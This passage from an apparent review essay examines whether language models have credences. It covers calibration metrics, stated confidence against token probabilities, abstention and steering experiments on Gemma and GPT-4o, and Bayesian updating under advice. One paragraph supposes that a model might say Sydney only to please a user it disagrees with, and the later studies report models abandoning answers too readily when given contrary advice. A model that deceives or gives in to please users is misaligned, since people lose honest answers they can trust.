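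They give another reason for leaving out "probably". They want to check whether a model's hedging matches its credence, since a model that says it is certain should have a high credence. If hedged replies helped determine the credence, the comparison would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" as a claim about the film plus a comment on the speaker's own state, and counting only the claim as assent.

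The definition gives strange results when hedged replies are common, although it is reasonable to keep a model's hedging separate from its credence. If a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.98, "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.001, its credence would be 0.91, based on replies it almost never gives. The definition also doesn't solve the problem of wording. If everyone used "Is it the case that…?", each claim would get a single number, but this would not show that the question measures confidence better than other wordings. The results also still depend on the temperature, because the formula uses token probabilities.

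Hofweber and colleagues limit the definition to "revealed belief", belief as it appears in a model's answers, and accept that it would not work for a model that can lie. In the Canberra exchange, the model might respond to the objection by saying Sydney only to please the user. The formula would show a loss of credence in Canberra, just as it would if the model had changed its mind. Hofweber and colleagues also expect a stronger belief to be harder to give up. But Dies and colleagues found that beliefs could differ in how well they survived a challenge even when a probe gave them similar probabilities, so one number probably doesn't capture everything about a belief's strength. The definition works well for a technical term, but to show that it picks out a state like human confidence, someone would have to find such a state by other means and check that the two agree.

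Hofweber and colleagues also ask which models ought to have consistent beliefs and credences. A model that has only been pretrained is trained to match text that contradicts itself, so they see nothing wrong with it giving a high credence to both a claim and its negation. They think rational norms apply to models that developers have trained further to be truthful, and could also apply to models trained on text chosen for its truth or connected to the world through something like perception.

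In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that people who aim at accuracy have a reason to keep their credences within the rules of probability, and his argument has since been applied to models that aim at truth. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film and 0.6 that he did not. Its score is 0.3² + 0.6², or 0.45, if he did, and 0.65 if he didn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that credences that break the rules of probability always have an alternative that scores better whatever the truth is.

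The argument shows what a truth-seeking model should do if it has credences, but not whether a given model does it. Hofweber and colleagues add that inconsistent answers would be hard to interpret, because they could result from a failure of rationality or from successful learning from inconsistent text. They also doubt that rules for revising credences in light of new evidence apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model.

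### Calibration and imitation

Researchers can compare a readout with the model's results, though not directly with its credence. A readout is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. The expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on 60 questions and gets 45 right, then states 50 per cent on 40 questions and gets 20 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

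A readout can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70 per cent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which answers to trust. Another model might state 95 per cent on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 32.5 per cent on the other 40, of which it gets 13 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a user can tell from its stated confidence which answers are more likely to be right.

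*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared measures of confidence in small Qwen models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28 per cent right. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement across ten answers, but agreement was twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had a low calibration error because, after rescaling, most of its values were close to the overall success rate. Agreement had the better average Brier score, which rewards both calibration and separation, at 0.147 against 0.171.

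Even a calibrated and informative readout may not be the model's own confidence. It could come from the imitation that worried Stephanie Lin and her colleagues. A calibrated person is less sure about obscure singers than about capital cities, so a model could state 60 per cent for the singers and 95 for the cities without using any estimate of its own accuracy. The wording of a question also contains much useful information. Ghosh and colleagues used a model's internal activity before it replied to try to predict whether its repeated answers would vary. In nine of 11 tests on factual recall, a probe on the first layer where prediction became possible did no better than a simple classifier given only the words of the question.

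In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence for each question, ranging from 5 per cent if none of its ten answers was right to 95 per cent if all were. After training, it stated either 5 or 95 per cent for nearly every new question. It was right 22.3 per cent of the time when it stated 5 per cent and 77.1 per cent of the time when it stated 95. When Cacioli shuffled the training numbers among the questions, the model's stated confidence became useless as a guide to whether it was right. The successful version was an unplanned change made after the original experiment failed. The training also made the model's trivia answers less accurate. Cacioli accepts that the model may only have learned to recognise surface features of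 easy and hard questions, in which case it would have become better at imitating confidence.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without changing the model. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, fitted a standard formula to a sample of questions with known answers, then used it to adjust a Llama model's stated confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.568 to 0.008, but this adjustment doesn't show what the model really thought. Poor calibration doesn't show that a model lacks real confidence either, since many people are sincerely overconfident.

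### Where the readouts disagree

Small models often give near-maximal confidence ratings whatever the question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion weights on 524 trivia questions and asked for a percentage confidence rating with each answer. On average, the models gave ratings of 95 per cent or more in 91.7 per cent of their replies. Two never gave a rating below 50 per cent. Replacing percentages with ten verbal categories did not help, and most of the models then answered almost no questions correctly. The study used minimal prompts and always selected the most likely token, so other conditions might produce more varied ratings. Cacioli notes that other researchers have found graded confidence in a larger Gemma model.

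A model's internal activity can vary more than the confidence it states. Before Cacioli retrained Gemma 3 4B, it stated near-maximal confidence 97.7 per cent of the time. Researchers often score a measure of confidence by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's stated confidence scored 0.554. A measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first tokens scored 0.701, and probes on its internal activity scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where Cacioli placed them.

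These results show that the model's activity contains information about which answers are right. They do not show that the model has an accurate confidence it fails to express, because, as with truth probes, the model may not use what the probe detects. The spread of token probabilities is stronger evidence in this respect because it is part of the model's output.

Other work suggests that stated confidence and accuracy depend on different patterns of activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one probe that predicts a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy and another that predicts its stated confidence. The probes read nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity, so a change along one direction would barely affect the other probe's reading. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes can also detect that a model is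 working from corrupted intermediate steps when its stated confidence gives no sign of this.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had two models, each with about 3 billion weights, answer factual questions and then rate their own answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they edited the transcript so that the model appeared to have given the correct one, and measured how far its preference between high and low ratings shifted. They then traced the cases where this edit sharply lowered the model's confidence, and found that a small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Within each model, these components were largely the same across different sets of questions. Steering ten of them cut the calibration error on one set from 0.492 to 0.111 in the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020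 in the Llama model. Lowering every rating would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, so this does not prove that the new ratings separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

In a further test, the Qwen model was asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, and had answered "architect". Across many such questions, replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered its preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on average. A plausible but wrong replacement, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and an absurd one, such as "board game", by 8.7. The components therefore responded to whether the model had chosen the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer was right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in its own answer rather than in the truth. This conclusion applies to these components and the cases selected for the test.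 In other cases the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and the ten most important components were all different from those in the selected cases, so some other part of the model may respond to the truth.

Token probabilities and stated confidence also disagree in larger models. Kumaran tested four models, including GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Kumaran proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, which is a claim about how the model will act.

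Stated confidence did better, however, when Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. It scored 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. Agreement did badly partly because the models sometimes repeated the same mistake. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, every extra answer agreed with the wrong one. With so few errors, the exact scores mean little, but the result shows that stated confidence isn't always the worst readout. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also reached conflicting conclusions, and finds that which measure appears best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

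This evidence supports Keeling and Street's warning most strongly for stated confidence in small models, where a single percentage carries very little information. For token probabilities and agreement, it supports a more limited conclusion: both often help predict which answers are right, but a readout can do this without measuring a credence. Someone who reports that a model lost confidence in Canberra should therefore say which readout fell, and ideally check that it also falls when she rewords the question.

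### The same gap in people

People can also sound more or less confident than they act. Keeling and Street suppose that a person with a given credence will usually report a number near it, although any single report may be off. Bets and other choices offer a separate check on these reports. Researchers can use behaviour to measure confidence in animals that report nothing. In experiments that Kumaran describes, a rodent chooses left or right according to a mixture of smells, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. A rodent that keeps waiting behaves as if it expects its choice to be correct.

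Ghosh and colleagues gave their models a similar choice. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of being right is above two thirds, and a model that is really 90 per cent sure can expect 0.7 points from answering. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, they stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they passed in 26.8 per cent of those cases when offered the choice. Overall, stated confidence had almost no correlation with the choices (−0.07).

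A person might also say that she is 90 per cent sure and then refuse a favourable bet, perhaps because she dislikes losing or because she exaggerated to impress her friends. Both explanations assume that she has a credence and that something else affected her words or her choice. We accept this assumption because her words and actions are usually consistent enough in the rest of her life. Whether a language model has such a credence is the question at issue, so a large gap between its statements and its choices could mean that one of them is a poor measure, or that there is no single state for them to measure.

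## Whether models act on their confidence

A person's confidence affects what she does. If she is unsure whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, she may look it up, refuse a bet or say that she doesn't know. Someone who identifies mental states by their functional role has much more reason to apply the word "confidence" to an internal state of a model that has effects like these than to a quantity that researchers can calculate but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

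### Confidence in animals

Psychologists had this problem earlier with animals, which cannot report how sure they are. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, distinguishes monitoring (judging one's own memory or knowledge) from control (using that judgement to guide behaviour). A student who stops revising when she thinks she has learned the material does both. The study lists dolphins, rats, rhesus macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and scrub jays among the animals that may have these abilities.

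In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to classify a noise as short or long. The rats got a large food reward for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. On some trials they could decline the test and take a small but guaranteed reward. They declined most often when the noise was of medium length, which made it hard to classify. They were also least accurate on these noises when they had to take the test. A rat that could tell when it was unsure would behave this way.

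A rat with no estimate of its own accuracy might do the same. Suppose a correct answer earns six pellets and declining earns three. After a noise of middling length, a rat that is right half the time earns three pellets on average by answering, and often gets nothing. It could learn to decline after such noises just as it learned to make one response to short noises and another to long ones. It would then be responding to the noise rather than to its own uncertainty. The same objection applies to the rodents described earlier that wait longer for a delayed reward after a good choice, if their choices about hard mixtures of smells have usually gone unrewarded. Researchers can weaken the objection by comparing right and wrong choices after an identical smell, because the smell cannot explain any difference in how long the animals wait.

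The results also depend on the task. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports a pilot study of four rats from a strain that had done well in an earlier study of this kind, but none sought information in the way the researchers were looking for. Pigeons failed the first such tests and did better when later researchers changed the task. Failing one test of this kind is therefore weak evidence that an animal or a language model lacks confidence.

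### Letting a model decline to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives language models much the same choice as the rats. The researchers had another model write three wrong options for each of 1,000 factual questions. For a question about who won an engineering prize in 2010, the options are three names and "Golden Gate". The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in full. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it declined only 4 per cent of the questions.

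In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted with the temperature that best matched probabilities to accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to state its confidence in words. The models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could result from a decision to abstain.

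The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, got 30.0 per cent right and 13.4 per cent wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer every question.

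To see whether confidence predicted these choices, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of abstaining at each level of first-phase confidence $C$:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_C C)}}$$

For GPT-4o, $b_0$ was 2.746 and $b_C$ was −4.871, so the curve predicts that the model will abstain 69 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.4 and 24 per cent of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The researchers estimated the model's implied threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77 per cent. They used a version of the curve that also accounted for question difficulty. The two values above, however, give a threshold of 2.746 / 4.871, or 56 per cent. Difficulty barely improved the prediction, so it is hard to see why including it would move the threshold by 20 points, and this discrepancy makes the threshold's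 exact position less well supported than its existence.

Confidence also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. The curve had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate and 1 means predicting perfectly. Values of this measure tend to be low even for useful predictions, but 0.106 is still modest. Someone who knew only the average rate would give a typical probability of 50.4 per cent to GPT-4o's actual choice on a question, and someone who also knew its confidence would give 54.2 per cent.

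The objection about the rats also applies here, since a model might abstain because a question looks obscure, without estimating its own chance of being right. The researchers tested three such explanations. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs, with the options in different orders. They also measured how closely the question matched text from Wikipedia, and summarised its meaning and form in ten numbers. Alone, these predictors had pseudo-R² values of 0.019, 0.005 and 0.017, all far below the value for confidence. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not just avoiding hard or obscure questions. However, the ten numbers captured only 23 per cent of the variation in the fuller description they summarised, so the model may have responded to features of the questions not covered by these measures.

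Stated confidence also helped predict abstention. For GPT-4o, it raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215 when added to token probability and the other predictors, even though it barely predicted accuracy, with a score of 0.546 where 0.5 is chance. The pattern was similar in the other three models. This fits Kumaran's proposal that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. In the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, however, stated confidence had almost no relation to whether the models passed on a question, so the connection may depend on the model or on how researchers present the choice.

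The researchers then trained a probe on Gemma's internal activity just before it answered in the first phase, to predict whether the answer would be right. After controlling for token probability and stated confidence, the probe's predictions were no better than chance at showing when Gemma would abstain. Gemma therefore seems to have acted on its confidence, even when this was misplaced, rather than on more accurate knowledge of its errors. People do this too. But the same activity also contained information that predicted abstention well beyond those two measures, with a score of 0.77. None of the other measures explained why, and the researchers do not know what this information represents.

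### Steering a model towards abstaining

First-phase confidence predicts abstention, but this alone does not show that one causes the other. So in the third phase the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. For questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the fifth option available, they calculated the gap between the probability of its best answer and the probability of abstaining. They chose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, averaged Gemma's internal activity for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They could then add the resulting pattern to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions, or subtract it.

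Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent of the questions without steering, 66.5 per cent under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 per cent in the low-confidence condition to 53.7 per cent in the high-confidence condition, as one would expect if it was answering questions it would otherwise have avoided.

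The pattern may represent something other than confidence. In the large-gap group, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.12 for abstaining. In the small-gap group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was close to abstaining on those questions. The difference between the groups therefore combines low confidence in an answer with a strong tendency to choose the fifth option, abstaining. Adding that tendency to a model would make it abstain more often even if its confidence in the answers had no effect on its behaviour.

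The researchers also estimated how the steering worked. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the shift in confidence as a change in the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of option 5, which was to abstain. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever this difference was negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and option 5 had an average of 0.25. If steering moved 0.07 from the best answer to option 5, the probabilities would be 0.30 and 0.32, and Gemma would abstain. The researchers would record this as a confidence shift of −0.14 that led to abstention, although the shift is just the change in probabilities that makes the model abstain. The 67.1 per cent figure is therefore weak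 evidence that confidence in the usual sense caused the effect.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* says the researchers built the pattern this way because a steering pattern should come from the situation in which it will be used. They used only correct answers so that the groups would not differ in accuracy, balanced the positions of the chosen options, and compared each question with itself before and after steering. When they allowed for difficulty, the share attributed to confidence was still about 71 per cent. These steps deal with differences between questions, but they do not separate confidence from a tendency to abstain.

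A better test would build the pattern from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible, and check whether steering with it also changed Gemma's stated confidence. The steering results show that a direction in Gemma's activity controls abstention, and the first two phases show that abstention is related to confidence measured beforehand. Together, these results make it plausible that confidence helps cause abstention, though less certain than the word "causal" in the title suggests.

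### Following an instructed threshold

In the last phase, the researchers asked each model to silently rate its chance of being right, answer if this was above a given threshold, and otherwise abstain by choosing option 5. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. All four models abstained more as it rose, and their first-phase confidence still helped to predict when they would do so. For GPT-4o, adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

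The models did not follow the instruction exactly. The last column of the table gives the instructed threshold at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-phase confidence was 80 per cent. If a model had compared its confidence with the threshold as instructed, this value would be 80 per cent.

| Model | Abstained when free to do so | Implied threshold when free | Switching point at 80% confidence |
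|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

GPT-4o often abstained when its confidence was well above the instructed threshold. The researchers suggest that it treated errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. It might also have generally favoured option 5, the option to abstain, or used an estimate of its own accuracy that differs from the adjusted token probability.

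The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and only about a third of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100 per cent. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80 per cent at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not unusual. Choosing it this way made it likely that the threshold would affect Gemma's behaviour, but did not guarantee that confidence would. Confidence had a small effect, raising the pseudo-R² from 0.342 to 0.368. Gemma's response depended heavily on the wording of the request, whereas a person who understands an instruction to answer only if she is sure can usually follow it in any reasonable wording.

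This phase also gives a reason to doubt the confidence measure used in the steering experiment. When option 5 was available, the probability that GPT-4o gave to its best answer correlated with abstaining at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for its first-phase confidence. The researchers conclude that the probability measured with option 5 available already reflects the decision to abstain. The probabilities they used to explain the effect of steering also came from prompts that offered option 5, so those should reflect the decision too.

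### How a model produces its stated confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model might work out its confidence only then, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, and retrieve that assessment when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B. They showed Gemma a question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence categories.

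Their method relies on the fact that the activity at each token in these models can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the prompt, a line break came directly after the answer and before the request for a confidence rating, so the request could not have affected the activity at the line break.

The researchers built a steering pattern from the difference between answers Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and answers it had rated "No chance". All the answers were correct and Gemma had no option to abstain, so this pattern avoids the main problem with the one in the abstention study. Gemma's stated confidence rose when the researchers added the pattern at the line break and fell when they subtracted it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma stated its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35.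 Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

Next, they damaged the information about the answer by replacing the vectors for its tokens with averages from other trials. Gemma's stated confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original layer 25 activity at only the line break recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring it at only the next token recovered none.

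The line break might have carried the content of the answer instead of an assessment of it. To check this, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from one question to another. When the copied activity came from a low-confidence answer, Gemma stated less confidence in an answer it had previously rated highly, and the reverse swap raised its confidence. These shifts were larger than any caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings. Activity that represented only the content of an answer would probably not transfer confidence to an unrelated question.

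Finally, the researchers blocked information from passing between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking it from the line break to the last token changed the stated confidence in about 21 per cent of cases. Blocking it from passing directly from the question and answer to the last token changed the stated confidence in only about 10 per cent, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the answer to the line break changed about 20 per cent, and this effect came in earlier layers. Information about confidence thus appears to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the model's statement.

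Kumaran and colleagues say these results rule out the idea that Gemma computes its confidence only when asked. The blocking results alone do not show this because, as the researchers acknowledge, information can move between tokens in layers before the block. Blocking also left the stated confidence unchanged in most cases, so Gemma must have other routes to it. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. But the steering and the swaps are strong evidence that Gemma forms an assessment before the request and uses it later. The researchers regard this as the main process but not the only one.

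Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activity at the line break explained a further 38 per cent, so the assessment was also more than a record of token probability. This is relevant to the worry that models only imitate the way people express confidence. Gemma's rating of an answer depended partly on a state it had formed about that answer before anyone asked for a rating, so the rating was not just a plausible number produced on request. The state could still reflect how sure a typical person would be about such an answer rather than Gemma's own chance of being right.

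Steering just before the answer had changed Gemma's behaviour in the abstention study, but it had no effect on the model's stated confidence. These findings are compatible, because abstaining was one of the options in the abstention study, and the activity just before an answer directly determines which option the model gives. However, they suggest that abstention and stated confidence depend on partly different processes. By contrast, when a person says she is unsure and then declines to answer, we normally assume that the same doubt explains both.

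### Noticing and correcting errors

A person who doubts her answer may check it and change it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined whether the assessment at the line break helps a model do this. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5 per cent right. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt. Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had recognised as wrong, and 27 per cent of those it had accepted. About a third of the wrong answers it changed became right, and its accuracy rose to 79.2 per cent.

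Stated confidence helped to predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would detect, scoring 0.737 at separating detected errors from missed ones. Token probability scored 0.481, about the same as guessing. When the researchers damaged the information about the answer, Gemma almost entirely lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activity at the line break recovered about 74 per cent of that ability. Removing this activity alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. The assessment at the line break can therefore guide Gemma's judgement of its own answer, but is not necessary for it.

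A model could detect some of its own errors using only the signal that produced the answer, because the most probable answer may still have a probability of only 0.3, which indicates that it is probably wrong. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is impossible because the signal is always strongest for the chosen answer. Their results are better evidence for a separate assessment than this argument, since the activity at the line break predicted which errors Gemma noticed and token probability did not.

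That activity also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could correct. A probe scored 0.614 at predicting which changed answers would become right, while Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs scored close to chance. A probe did better in Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.774.

### How much of the human role this covers

These studies support the claim that some models have a state that plays part of the functional role of confidence. In Gemma, a state that forms after the answer affects both how sure the model says it is and whether it accepts the answer as correct. Confidence measured in advance also predicts when several models will decline to answer. Researchers could connect these findings more closely by letting a model answer, offering it the chance to withdraw the answer for a small penalty, and swapping the activity at the line break. If the swap changed the model's stated confidence and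 its withdrawals together, one state would be playing more of the role that confidence plays in a person.

None of the experiments tested whether a model feels doubt. A system could decline questions and correct its mistakes in these ways whether or not it felt anything. This limitation matters to those who think confidence is partly a feeling, but not to those who define it entirely by its causes and effects.

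The experiments also provide little evidence about whether models care about being wrong. Gemma checked its answers because the researchers asked it to, and the prompt in the second phase of the abstention study included an instruction to be careful. A person who cares about being right will often check without being told, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers could look for something similar by varying the penalty for errors in a game like the one Ghosh and colleagues used, where a right answer earned one point and passing earned nothing. With a penalty of $L$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, so raising the penalty from two points to nine raises the threshold from 67 to 90 per cent. A model that adjusted its behaviour to match, without being told the thresholds, would be taking account of the penalty,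 though even this might show only that it was good at following the rules of the game.

People also build lasting knowledge of their own strengths and weaknesses. Someone who has often been wrong about dates learns to look them up. Gemma's confidence ratings were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.63 between separate runs on the same questions and answers. But its weights were fixed and it had no memory of the earlier run, so it made each assessment afresh. The studies examined one answer at a time and did not test whether a model has a general view of what it is good at, or could improve that view with experience.

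The models in these studies are older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Outside researchers can run the abstention test on a closed model if they can obtain its token probabilities, but steering and swapping require access to its internal activity, which is why the steering used Gemma and not GPT-4o. The models in the abstention study also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, whereas many current systems do write it out. Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of their experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights. Swapping the activity at the line break again changed the model's stated confidence, but removing that activity did not, probably because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning.

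## Whether models revise their confidence as evidence requires

Confidence that guides a person's choices should also respond to evidence. Someone who is fairly sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should become less sure when a well-informed friend says it is Sydney, and how much less depends on how often the friend is right. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate the size of this change, so researchers with a reasonable measure of a model's confidence can check whether that confidence changes by the right amount.

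### The ideal update

Take a question with two options. Let $H$ be the claim that the model's first answer is right, and let $E$ be some advice about the question. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ after the advice, and a matching formula gives the probability that $H$ is false:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} \qquad P(\neg H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}{P(E)}$$

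Dividing the first by the second removes $P(E)$ and leaves the theorem in odds form:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The new odds that the first answer is right are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the advice if that answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

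Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80, so the odds are four to one in favour of its answer. A source that is right 70 per cent of the time recommends the other option. The probability of that recommendation is 0.3 if the model is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. The new odds are 4 × 0.3/0.7, or 1.71, and the new confidence is about 0.63. An ideal observer, which follows this calculation exactly, would keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the source had agreed instead, the odds would have risen to 9.33 and the confidence to 0.90.

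Both pieces of advice are equally strong, since the contrary advice divides the odds by 7/3 and the supporting advice multiplies them by 7/3. But an ideal observer's confidence falls by 0.17 after the contrary advice and rises by only 0.10 after the supporting advice, because confidence that is already fairly high has more room to fall than to rise. A model that loses more confidence from contrary advice than it gains from supporting advice may therefore be updating correctly. The formula also implies that, on a question with two options, an ideal observer changes its answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence.

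In the Canberra exchange, nobody states how reliable the user is, so the model would have to estimate it. Suppose the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.99, Sydney is the only alternative, and users are ten times as likely to insist on Sydney if it is the capital as they are if Canberra is. The odds in favor of Canberra then fall from 99 to 9.9, and the model's confidence falls to about 0.91. The model could reasonably express slightly less confidence, but it should not change its answer.

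### Advice from another model

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues compared models with an ideal observer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters "a" and "b". They used a temperature of 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

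A second prompt then repeated the question and gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose its answers and accuracy freely. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx". Gemma's first answer was either visible in the transcript or replaced by "xx". When it was hidden, Gemma had no record of what it had said, although the researchers had recorded its choice and confidence. Nobody can run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answers.

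Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With contrary advice, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias.

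They also found that Gemma departed from the ideal when its first answer was hidden. Contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. In the worked case, a fall 2.58 times the ideal size would lower the model's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. An ideal observer's confidence would fall that far only if the source was right about 87 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over many questions and levels of accuracy, and the ratio for any one case could be quite different.

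The rates at which Gemma changed its answer support the same conclusion. An ideal observer would ignore an adviser that was right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, but Gemma switched half the time when its initial confidence was 0.77. With advisers that were right 60 and 70 per cent of the time, it switched half the time at initial confidences of 0.92 and 0.96, where an ideal observer would have switched only below 0.60 and 0.70. Gemma also changed hidden answers when it received no advice, but much less often, and those changes were due to random sampling.

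The study's title calls this underconfidence "under criticism", which fits the hidden condition poorly. Gemma could not see its first answer, so nothing in the prompt showed that anyone disagreed with it. The advice was contrary only in that it opposed the option Gemma's weights made more likely.

In the Canberra exchange, as in most conversations, the first answer is visible. The table gives the average gap between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's, with confidence measured from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean the model ended up less confident than it should have been.

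| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Supporting | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Supporting | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Contrary | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Contrary | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

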